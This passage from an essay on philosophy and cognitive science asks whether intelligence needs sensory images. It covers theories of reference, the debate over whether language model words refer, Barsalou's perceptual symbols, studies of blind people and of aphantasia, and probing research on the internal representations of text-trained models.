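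The string also has a finite number of possible values, 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰. That number has more than 24,000 digits, but each value still fits more than one possible scene. If you move the cup by a hundredth of a pixel, or replace it with another from the same set, every pixel may stay the same. Considered only by its content, then, a stored picture also stands for a class, which contains all the scenes that would have produced it. This class is usually much narrower than the one the word "cup" covers, and Tintner was right that a picture is more specific than a word. But a long enough description, such as the string of bits, can be just as narrow.

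### History instead of resemblance

If neither descriptions nor likenesses settle which individual a representation is about, something else must. The American philosopher Saul Kripke proposed an answer for names in lectures he gave in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, summarises the theory roughly as follows:

A speaker's use of a name *N* refers to an object *O* if and only if a causal chain of speakers links the speaker to an initial baptism, in which somebody used *N* to name *O*.

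Each new speaker in the chain must also intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Kripke gives the example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The man doesn't have this intention, so his new use of the name does not refer to the emperor.

An example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen (2023), shows why Kripke thought a name's history, rather than a description, determines whom it refers to. A student called Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which claims that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is a description of Gödel. Yet when Luke texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, he says something false about Peano,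 not something true about Gödel. He refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back to Peano, even though what he believes describes Gödel.

The same reasoning applies to pictures. If the photographer's lens is dirty and Anna's picture comes out looking more like Beth, it is still a (bad) picture of Anna because the light came from her, just as the name came from Peano.

Putnam extended the account to words for kinds. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who can. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs and sensations, and "water" would still have referred to a different liquid on each planet. So even a complete set of sensory images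 does not determine what a word refers to.

### Can a system that only reads refer to anything?

Tintner's defenders can accept all of this and use it to argue against symbolic systems. If contact with things fixes reference, then the words of a system that has only received text seem to lack reference, since the system has had no contact with anything. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) retells a thought experiment of this kind that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used in 2020. A superintelligent octopus listens in on people's conversations and learns to use "coconut" just as they do. Bender and Koller say it doesn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to any coconut.

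Mandelkern and Linzen reply with a thought experiment of their own. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to hold a normal conversation, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They think most people would accept that Izzy has joined the community of English speakers and is talking about Peano. Like everyone else alive, he has never met Peano, but the words on his screen came from people whose use of them already had the right history.

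Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to predict which words come next. The words that go into a model have a history of use, so the words that come out may have inherited that history. Whether they have depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled. They also ask only whether the model's *words* refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

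Much of the dispute since then has been about Kripke's condition that a speaker must intend to keep the old reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very light, implicit intention like a young child's is enough, and leave open whether a model can have one. Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need any. Kripke required the intention because people can give an old name to something new. A language model is built to continue the practices in its training text, so its design provides the continuity that an intention provides in a person.

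Koch's argument needs a small repair, because a model is not tied to the uses of a name in its training text. If a user tells a chatbot about an aardvark called Napoleon, the chatbot will then use the name for the aardvark. The chain in this case starts with the user, who has named a real animal. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green called Koch's route needlessly controversial and proposed that producing grammatical sentences in the right way is enough for the words to keep their usual meaning. Koch answered that this isn't enough for people, since someone whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not used the word.

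Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both the inheritance argument and the idea that design can replace intention. They argue that a general connection to a community is too coarse to fix what a speaker means on a particular occasion. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. When a person says this, their intention determines which reading is correct. If a model produces it without any intention, they argue, nothing determines the reading, so the sentence has no meaning.

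Proper names raise the same problem, because many people share them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of men are called Muhammad, while a model has only one vector (a list of numbers) for the name. If most of the training text that uses the name is about a famous boxer, the name might refer to him even when a bank's chatbot is telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score.

This example is weaker than it looks, because although a model may start with one vector for a name, it then adjusts that vector according to the surrounding words. "Muhammad" therefore gets a different vector next to "heavyweight" than next to "credit score". In the bank's case, the name has also just come from the customer's own record. But this doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection that many things have causes without representing them. A dent in a car door comes from a particular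 lamp post but is not about the lamp post. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly suggests that an inherited link may not be enough unless the system has also acquired, through learning or selection, functions that involve the world.

Other critics accept part of the case that a model's words can refer to things. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names continue any human chain of communication but argues that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true or false. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that a lack of perception can't by itself settle whether a model's words refer, but warns that treating reference as only a historical link from a word back to an object makes it "look too thin".

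*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects instead that a model trained on text learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris *is* the capital of France. What people say can be false, as it was for Luke, whose source was wrong about Peano. But someone who learned about Paris at school and has never been there also relies on what people say. The paper's answer is that people can go from a sentence to the state of the world and ask whether the sentence is true. This gives them a real advantage in finding things out over a system that can't check, but reference doesn't require checking, since Luke could refer to Peano without checking anything.

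The dispute over reference also matters less for AGI than it first appears. Luke refers to Peano but could not answer the simplest question about Peano's life. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that are, strictly speaking, meaningless. If intelligence depends on which problems a system can solve, as Johnston and Williams define it, then reference is not enough for intelligence and not obviously necessary. Even if a defender of the argument proved that a model's words refer to nothing, they would still have to show that this prevents the model from solving some problem.

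### What is left of steps 1 and 3

Step 1 holds only for general words. "Cup", "reach" and even a page of adjectives don't settle which individual is meant, and adding more general words can't guarantee an answer. But names, serial numbers and indexicals are symbols too, and they don't work by describing. The step also gives images no advantage, since a picture with no history doesn't settle which individual it shows.

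Step 3 is left with a requirement for contact, which supports the information claim but not the format claim. Contact with an individual can be second-hand. People can talk about Napoleon because others met him two centuries ago and passed on his name, and a system might acquire the name in the same way. But nobody can learn second-hand what Perry's professor didn't know, that the meeting starts *now*, because neither a guidebook nor a film can contain that knowledge.

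Suppose a household robot has a database of every cup in the kitchen, each with its own number, and is told to fetch cup B17. The number identifies the cup, but the robot still has to find out where both it and the cup are. A camera would help, and so would a radio tag that transmits "B17" from the shelf. Even a text message can be enough if it arrives at the right moment, as when a colleague writes to the professor that the meeting is starting, but the same message would be useless a year later. A system that receives nothing new can keep the name "B17" indefinitely but has no way to learn that somebody has dropped the cup.

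## People who have never seen, or who have no mental images

Arguments that thought depends on the senses usually start from how people think. Aristotle held that nobody can think without mental images. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, sighted people still commonly feel that inner pictures are an irreplaceable part of their thinking. Blind people are an obvious problem for the view that thought needs such pictures, since they talk like everyone else and show no sign of lacking concepts. Tintner relied on a more careful account, the Barsalou theory that he and Waser quarrelled over on the mailing list.

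### Barsalou's perceptual symbols

In the late twentieth century, most cognitive scientists assumed that the brain translates what it perceives into a separate code and then thinks in that code. The code's symbol for a chair would look no more like a chair than the word "chair" does. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, argued that the brain never makes this translation. On his theory, it thinks with the same systems it uses to perceive, in four steps:

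1. **Capture.** Looking at a car produces a pattern of activity in the visual areas of the brain. Attention selects part of the pattern, such as the shape of a door, and the brain stores a record of that part. It stores similar records from hearing, touch and movement, and from inner states such as fear.
2. **Combination.** As the person walks round the car, looks under the bonnet and climbs in, the brain links these records according to where each part is. Records of other cars later join them. Barsalou calls the result a simulator, and in his theory the simulator is the person's concept of a car.
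3. **Re-enactment.** When the person thinks about cars with none in sight, the simulator partly reactivates the brain areas that were active before. Each simulation represents one way a car might be, and a single simulator can produce any number of them.
4. **Binding.** When the person sees a particular object, the simulator tries to produce a simulation that fits it. If it succeeds, the person takes the object to be a car, and the brain ties the general concept to this individual. The simulator can then fill in what is out of view, such as the engine.

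People can also use simulations to plan. In one of Barsalou's examples, someone in a restaurant wants to hide from a person coming in. They simulate holding up the newspaper on the table, then the matchbook, and find that only the newspaper would cover their face. Tintner meant this kind of process when he wrote about imaginative simulation.

But Tintner treated symbols and images as competing alternatives, whereas Barsalou's stored records are both. They partly resemble what they stand for, and the brain can combine them into new concepts and use them to form thoughts that are true or false. In *Grounding Symbolic Operations in the Brain’s Modal Systems*, the abstract of a talk, Barsalou criticised researchers who had dismissed such symbolic operations as irrelevant to human thought, and said he found it difficult to imagine intelligent computation without them.

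Barsalou's records of neural activity also differ from photographs, which register a scene without identifying anything in it. He used this difference to answer the old objection that a picture of a tiger seems to need a definite number of stripes, while people can think of a tiger without any number in mind. He argued that some neurons respond to stripes regardless of their number, so a record of their activity can represent a striped animal without specifying how many stripes it has.

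Like Putnam with his ant, Barsalou thought that resemblance doesn't determine what an image represents. The same drawing of a skyscraper could stand for the Empire State Building, for skyscrapers in general or for clothing made in New York, depending on its context and what caused it. His theory therefore doesn't support the idea that images stand for individuals by nature while symbols stand only for classes.

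### The action-sentence effect

If people understand language by re-enacting experience, then understanding a sentence about an action should involve the brain systems that control movement. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported a sign of this, which they called the action-sentence compatibility effect. People judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand either toward their body or away from it. Some sentences described a movement toward the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others a movement away, such as "You handed the pen to Art". In the first experiment, with 35 people, answers came faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the average response time.

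Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested a later version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Glenberg was a coauthor. They preregistered the study, putting their methods and planned analysis on record in advance. After exclusions, they had data from 1,278 people, 903 of them native English speakers.

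Each participant sat at a keyboard turned so that one end was close to their body. They held down a key in the middle while a sentence played through headphones. If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a key at the near or the far end, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. Morey and colleagues measured how long people took to let go. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect below 50 ms would be too small to matter, and that one above 100 ms would agree with the earlier research.

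Among native speakers, the average time after a "toward" sentence was 1,928 ms for a matching movement and 1,929 ms for a mismatching one. After an "away" sentence, it was 1,942 ms for a matching movement and 1,941 ms for a mismatching one, so the two one-millisecond differences cancel out. No laboratory found a reliable effect.

Morey and colleagues thought the result weakened the case from similar experiments, and they advised researchers to be cautious about using this one. They did not think it refuted theories like Barsalou's, because other evidence, including brain scans that show motor activity while people process language, comes from different methods. *Sentence-based mental simulations* adds that even if the effect is real, it may come from the last few words people read, such as "to you", and not from the meaning of the whole sentence.

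Even a reliable effect would not have established Tintner's conclusion. Motor activity during reading might be a by-product of understanding, just as many people tap a foot to music but could hear it without tapping. Studying people who lack a sense or mental images is a better way to find out whether either is necessary.

### What blind people know about colour and animals

The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had never seen might learn to call marigolds yellow but suppose that "yellow" meant a texture. But later research has found that blind adults know that orange is more like red than like blue, and that staring lasts longer than peeking.

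The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied the sources and limits of this knowledge. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with two sighted groups, 20 people in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants in the laboratory study received cards with animal names in Braille or print. They ordered some of the cards by size or height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, skin texture or colour.

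On average, the blind and sighted groups ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order. But individual blind people were less accurate. Their agreement with the online group's ranking averaged about 50%, compared with 81% for sighted people in the laboratory. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

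The sorting task showed a bigger difference between features. In the table below, agreement is a correlation, where 1 would mean that the two groups sorted the animals in the same pattern. Ease of description is an index that rises when sighted people use fewer different words for their piles and agree more on them.

| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
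| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, as Locke imagined, they should have done best on it. Sighted people put white animals, such as polar bears, sheep and swans, in one pile and pink ones, pigs and flamingos, in another, but the blind group's results showed no such piles.

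Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it. For example, they think bats have the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This works less well for colour, since knowing that swans and crows are both birds doesn't help someone infer that one is white and the other black.

A letter responding to the study, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colours* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), disputed what the colour result showed about language. A feature can be easy to describe even though people rarely describe it. Sighted people have little reason to tell each other that polar bears are white, so a blind person may seldom hear it. If so, the result shows only that blind people don't get enough descriptions, not that they fail to learn from them.

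Blind people seem to understand how colour works better than they remember which animal has which colour. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Bedny's group, addresses the claim that people born blind must lack deep knowledge of visual phenomena. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, reports that blind participants drew conclusions about the colours of completely unfamiliar objects from their category alone, much as sighted participants did. For example, somebody who knows that lemons grow yellow but factories can paint a car any colour can expect two lemons to match more often than two cars. Barratt considers it almost certain that blind people get this knowledge from language.

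Blind people may even pick up associations that seem purely visual. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, although less strongly than sighted people did.

Colour is the best test of Tintner's argument here because only sight detects it. A person can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, and *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as shape and size "remappable" because another sense can take over from sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted*, a preregistered study from 2025, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects that people can pick up. But for colour, a person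 who has always been blind depends on what others say, rather like a system that receives only text.

The results for colour fit the information claim well. Blind people learn that polar bears are white only if somebody sees this and mentions it, and they are missing many facts of this kind. The results fit the format claim less well, because it implies that some knowledge about colour can exist only as images, and blind people know a good deal about colour without ever having seen it.

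Tintner's defenders could point out that the claim also covers *using* knowledge. In earlier research, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. This might mean a fact learned from words is less useful than one learned by seeing. But a blind person also has less reason to sort fruit by colour, since colour won't help them find a banana in a bowl.

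Defenders could also say that a blind person doesn't know what red looks like. That is true, but it is harder to name a problem this stops the person from solving if they can get the relevant facts another way. A blind person can't tell a red sock from a green one by touch, but can sort socks with a phone app that names colours aloud. Judging whether two shades of paint look good together would be a harder test.

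Barsalou pointed out that damage to visual areas disrupts thinking about birds and other categories that people know mainly by sight, which suggested that such concepts depend on vision. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, which compared 21 adults blind from birth with 22 sighted adults, found that the blind group also had brain networks specialised for living things. The two groups agreed less about how similar birds are to each other than about how similar places or mammals are. Their concepts of birds therefore differ in detail, but people don't need to have seen animals for their brains to process them as a distinct category.

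### People without mental images

People with aphantasia cannot form mental images at will, although most of them have normal sight. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* estimates that about 2% to 5% of people have it. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton noticed how much people differ in their ability to visualise, and remarked that scientists in particular seemed to do it poorly. Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a questionnaire on how vivid a person's mental images are.

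Barsalou's theory allows for people who have no mental images. He defined perceptual symbols as unconscious brain activity that may or may not produce a conscious image, so a person could think with them without being aware of an image. Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, tested this idea with 30 people with aphantasia and 29 others. Participants saw the name of a thing followed by another word, and decided whether the second word named a part of the thing, as "horns" does for "bull".

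The pairs whose correct answer was no came in two versions. Some participants got unrelated words, so they could answer correctly just by noticing whether the two words went together. Others got related words, such as "banana" and "chimpanzee", which made that shortcut unreliable. Barsalou and a colleague, Karen Solomon, had argued in earlier work that people then have to simulate the object, which takes longer. Correct yes answers did take longer in the harder version, averaging 956 ms compared with 819 ms. The two groups did not differ reliably in speed or accuracy.

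Speed and colleagues also had other people rate each pair on questions such as whether the part appeared in their first mental image of the object. In the harder version, these ratings helped predict response times for participants with and without aphantasia. Speed and colleagues took this as evidence that people with aphantasia simulate objects unconsciously.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. The 59 participants were divided between two groups and two versions, with only about 15 in each combination, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The visual ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in response times. Speed and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might have relied on abstract knowledge, for instance by listing the parts of a blouse in words until they reached "sleeve". They doubt this because it would not explain the link with the visual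 ratings, but they grant that the ratings might reflect some aspect of language they had not measured.

Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether people with aphantasia have unconscious images. Some use binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person is aware of only one at a time. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand normally makes the person more likely to see that one. In a study by Purkart and colleagues, participants learned to associate colours with striped patterns, but for people with aphantasia, the colours did not later make them more likely to see the matching pattern. In another experiment, people with aphantasia read sentences about hand actions, such as pulling a hair off an arm, and showed none of the motor response the researchers were looking for.

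Brain scans suggest otherwise. Cabbai and colleagues played evocative sounds, such as a crowd of seagulls, to people with aphantasia. The participants reported no images, but while they simply listened, a computer could identify the sounds better than chance from activity in their primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. When they deliberately tried to imagine what they heard, the computer could no longer do this.

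Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an image. Activity in the visual cortex can differ between seagulls and traffic without having parts that correspond to the parts of a seagull. The difference also doesn't show that the person uses this activity to think, and Speed and colleagues leave open what role it plays in cognition.

Tintner said that most simulation is unconscious, so a person who reports no images and still thinks normally is not a counterexample to his claim. But if he assumed an unconscious image whenever somebody managed without a conscious one, no result could count against his claim. He would need independent evidence of the image, which researchers are looking for in the rivalry and brain-scan studies.

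Lacking conscious imagery does have drawbacks. According to *Missing images* (2025), several studies have found that people with aphantasia remember fewer details of their own past, including times, places and emotions as well as how things looked. In *The heart's eye* (2025), they also had weaker brain responses and smaller heart-rate changes than people with very vivid imagery when trying to imagine a loved one or an intimate scene. People with aphantasia are also less likely to become absorbed in a story, although they can understand it.

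People with aphantasia, however, often do well on the problems that should most require images. In one study, they were better than other people at mental rotation, the task of working out whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. They more often reported using logic and rules instead of picturing the object turning. The result counts against the idea that such problems require conscious images, though unconscious images may have helped.

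Nobody has settled what causes aphantasia. *Interoception, insula, and agency* (Silvanto, 2025) proposes that the brains of people with aphantasia make poor use of signals from inside the body, such as the heartbeat, so their predictions of what an imagined thing would look like are too weak to produce a conscious image. If this is right, imagery depends partly on the body as well as on the eyes. That would not by itself show that intelligence does too, because people with aphantasia can solve many problems without conscious images.

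### From human minds to machines

All of these people have bodies and at least some senses. Blind people hear, touch and move around, and people with aphantasia usually see as well as anyone else. The studies are therefore evidence that intelligence does not require sight or conscious pictures, but not that it can do without sensory experience altogether. Tintner can accept this, because his images included touch and movement, and he did not require them to be conscious.

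It is hard to see how research on people could test the broader claim, because no one grows up without any senses. Someone who is both deaf and blind can still learn a language through touch. Even in Mandelkern and Linzen's thought experiment, Izzy, the man in the deprivation chamber, can see a screen.

Even if Barsalou is right that every human concept depends on the senses, this might be a result of how the brain evolved. He notes that evolution often uses existing mechanisms for new purposes. Animals could see and move long before any of them could talk, so when abstract thought appeared, it could use perceptual systems that already existed. An engineer doesn't have to start with an animal's brain, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need the fingers that people learn to count on.

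Evidence that people rely on something is less useful than evidence that they can do without it, because reliance shows only one way a mind can work. If one person understands how colour works without ever having seen it, then not every mind needs sight for that understanding, however many people do rely on it.

Even so, a machine without eyes might do worse than a blind person. Barsalou thought that inherited mechanisms for processing space, objects, movement and emotion guide the development of simulators. A blind child is born with these mechanisms and has a body to explore a room with. A computer has neither unless somebody builds them in or it acquires something equivalent through training. Blind people's success shows that vision isn't essential, but it doesn't show that words would be enough for a system that started with nothing else.

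Some of Barsalou's objections to a separate, non-perceptual code don't apply to machines. He complained that there was little direct evidence of such a code in the brain, and that nobody had explained how the brain would translate perceptions into it. For a robot with a range finder, engineers can answer both points, because they wrote the code and designed the device that turns distances into numbers. He also complained that such codes had proved cumbersome and brittle for reasoning about space and time. That objection does apply to computers, but he was judging the programs available in 1999, which leaves open whether better ones could do the job.

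He also rejected functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does and not on what it is made of. In his theory, concepts are partly made of sensory and motor activity, which suggests that a machine with different sensors would have different concepts from a person's and could find it hard to think as people do. But the argument about AGI is about how many problems the machine can solve, and it might solve them using different concepts.

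Even a machine with a camera might have no images in Barsalou's sense. He discussed a common kind of neural network whose connections start with random strengths. Two such networks can learn from the same input and form different internal patterns for the same thing, so he regarded the link between pattern and thing as arbitrary, like the link between a word and its meaning. By his standard, such a network connected to a camera would get information about particular cups but might still represent them in a form that isn't perceptual. He made an exception for networks that use the same connections to perceive things and to think about them.

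## Language models trained with and without images

Unlike people born blind, a language model trained only on text cannot touch, hear or move, so it is the closest existing thing to the kind of mind that would be impossible if the argument were right.

To train a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every vector according to the ones around it. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the text reads "The cup fell off the" and the next word is "table", the training program slightly changes the model's internal settings so that "table" gets a higher probability next time. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. According to *Large language models without grounding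 recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

Companies usually add a second stage of training, in which people write example answers or judge the ones the model produces. These people have bodies, so some of what they know from experience may get into the model, but only as text and scores.

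Although text goes in and text comes out, everything in between is arithmetic on vectors. The format claim concerns what a system holds inside, so somebody has to look there. Researchers do this with a probe, a small program that tries to read one fact from the model's vectors. If **h** is the vector at some layer after the model has read a text, a linear probe calculates

ŷ = **w** · **h** + b

The probe multiplies each number in **h** by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, b, to get ŷ. The researcher adjusts the weights until ŷ matches the right answer for one set of texts, then tests the probe on texts not used in training. If it works, the vectors contain the information in a simple form. But the probe might be relying on something obvious in the wording, so careful researchers train a second probe on a model with random settings and count only how much better the first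 probe does.

### What text alone can yield

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game on a board of 64 squares in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and turn them over. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on sequences of legal moves. The model never received a picture of a board, and the lists of moves did not show which discs had changed colour. Yet the researchers could work out the position on the board from the model's internal states.

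*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) lists studies in which researchers used linear probes to find coordinates in space and time inside language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a chart on which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They reported that the models had learned part of this structure from text alone. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) describes related studies by Ellie Pavlick and others, in which a model trained on text arranged colours and directions in nearly the same way as a model that had also learned from images.

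These results complicate the format claim. If a model's vectors for red, orange and blue are spaced roughly as the colours are, they are an image in the broad sense, because they mirror the relations between the colours. The model made that image from words, so even if some knowledge requires images, a system that only reads may be able to construct them.

However, a model can hold a structure without using it. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, mention an experiment by Lepori and colleagues in which language models read a record of random steps through a hidden network of places. The models came to represent the network's layout but largely failed to use it. A successful probe is therefore evidence only about the half of the format claim that concerns holding knowledge.

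### Spiegel's objection

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a computer science doctoral student at Brown University, argued that the Othello result is weak evidence about the physical world. He wrote that Othello "fundamentally resides in the land of symbols" because it can be played entirely with pen and paper, unlike sweeping a floor or driving a car. A list of moves also provably determines the position on the board, but he saw no reason to think a verbal description could give a complete picture of the world.

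He is right that descriptions are incomplete, but so are photographs. The two-joint arm needed only two numbers about the light bulb to reach it. A floor-sweeping robot needs many more, and needs them continually, which supports the information claim. It also needs motors, but its control program may do only arithmetic. So the fact that pen and paper can't sweep a floor doesn't show that symbols can't represent the sweeping.

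The colour and place probes are also a partial answer, because neither colour nor geography is a game with a complete written record. No text lists how different every pair of colours looks, yet models recovered some of the pattern from the way people write. The picture they recovered was incomplete, though, and Spiegel could say that it isn't enough for dishes.

Spiegel's other objection applies even to Othello. Later analysis suggested that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb, some of which fail in certain games. One rule was that B4 is empty if it does not come before A4 in the list of moves. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so he expects it to learn whatever is easiest, which is seldom an accurate model of the world. He thinks language models have memorised extremely abstract rules about how symbols follow one another.

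*LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) makes a similar suggestion about chess. A model that completes records of games can play quite well, but Wallis argues that it is continuing a sequence of moves and need not represent any pieces. The notation doesn't record whether a knight is the same one that was earlier on another square. His own example shows how easily a reader can lose track, because he treats "Nf3" and "Nc6" in an opening as the same knight at different times, when the first is White's and the second is Black's. A player who made this mistake would soon attempt an illegal move, so a model that plays whole games well must keep track of the pieces somehow, either by representing them or by using rules that have the same effect.

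Similarly, a few thousand rules of thumb that together give the right position in most Othello games are an imperfect model of the board. Their failure rate matters more than whether they deserve the name "world model", and a researcher can measure it by testing positions unlike those in training.

Spiegel's conclusion also gives Tintner little support. He doubts that joining a vision system to a language model will produce an AGI, because the two may attach inconsistent meanings to the same thing. He wants AI to learn by interacting with an environment, and to process images, text and video with a single perception system. He therefore relies on the action claim and is sceptical of the most obvious way to satisfy the format claim. He also builds step 4 of the argument into his definition of AGI, which requires that a system can repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food.

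### Words that smell, and words that move

To test whether text teaches some things better than others, Xu and colleagues compared people's judgments of about 4,442 words with those of four language models. The human judgments came from two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven of the 18 rating scales measured qualities not directly tied to the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it and by using their torso.

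GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on text, ranked words by pleasantness almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. All the models agreed with people less on the senses, and least on movement. Xu and colleagues also compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no clear evidence that the model did worse than another person would.

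| Model | Trained on images as well as text | Other qualities (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues then asked whether training on images explained the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from Google's PaLM to its Gemini. They reasoned that images should help most on scales closely related to sight. In the human ratings, for example, how easily people can imagine a thing is strongly correlated with how much they experience it by sight (0.69), while taste is unrelated to sight (0.01). How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement, but only about 26% in Gemini's.

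The result suggests that images helped, but it is far from a controlled test. GPT-4 was newer and more capable than GPT-3.5 and differed from it in many ways, and OpenAI has not published the details. GPT-3.5's taste ratings matched individual people's ratings much less closely than those people's ratings matched one another. GPT-4 closed this gap almost completely, which is hard to attribute to images because pictures don't convey taste. Gemini was also trained on images but still fell short of people on every sensory scale.

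Another problem is what the ratings measure. At first the models kept answering that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how much *human beings* experience each thing. A good score therefore shows that a model can predict what people say about their experience, which it could reasonably learn from text.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether text could fill the gap. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on numerical human ratings of about 2,400 English words. They calculated how similar each pair of words was in sensory and bodily qualities, according to people and according to the model. Training raised the correlation between the two sets of similarities from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for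 English words. The model also improved on movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

So the models in Xu and colleagues' study may have lacked information that text could supply, rather than a particular format. The ratings came from people with bodies, which is what we would expect if the models lacked information. But the improvement may be shallow, because training on ratings might mostly teach a model how to fill in rating scales. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead, it did not improve on five of the eleven scales.

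Chlapanis and colleagues updated the comparison with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, from colour and touch to morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

Chlapanis and colleagues found a much bigger difference between models and people when the models could answer freely. People who are asked what comes to mind for an abstract word like "art" may mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more words that are merely associated with the given word, and fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers sorted the answers for 293 abstract nouns into four types and compared how often each type occurred for each noun. No model had a correlation above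 0.37 with people, while the estimated agreement among people was 0.97. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can identify the sensory and emotional aspects of a concept when asked but don't draw on them as people do. This matters more for using language models to study human minds than for the argument about AGI, because a system that associates "justice" with "law" instead of a feeling of anger may still solve the same problems.

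### Does sensing boost thinking?

Chalmers starts with an extreme case, a "pure thinker" that can think but has never had senses or even mental imagery. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart so they couldn't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure of his own existence.

Chalmers argues that if people can coherently conceive of a pure thinker, then one is possible unless something rules it out. He considers several things that might, including Barsalou's theory of concepts, but points out that even Barsalou allows that an AI might have concepts with no basis in the senses. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could do arithmetic, prove that there are infinitely many primes and form hypotheses about the structure of the world, but could not fully understand redness, pain or how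 to ride a bicycle.

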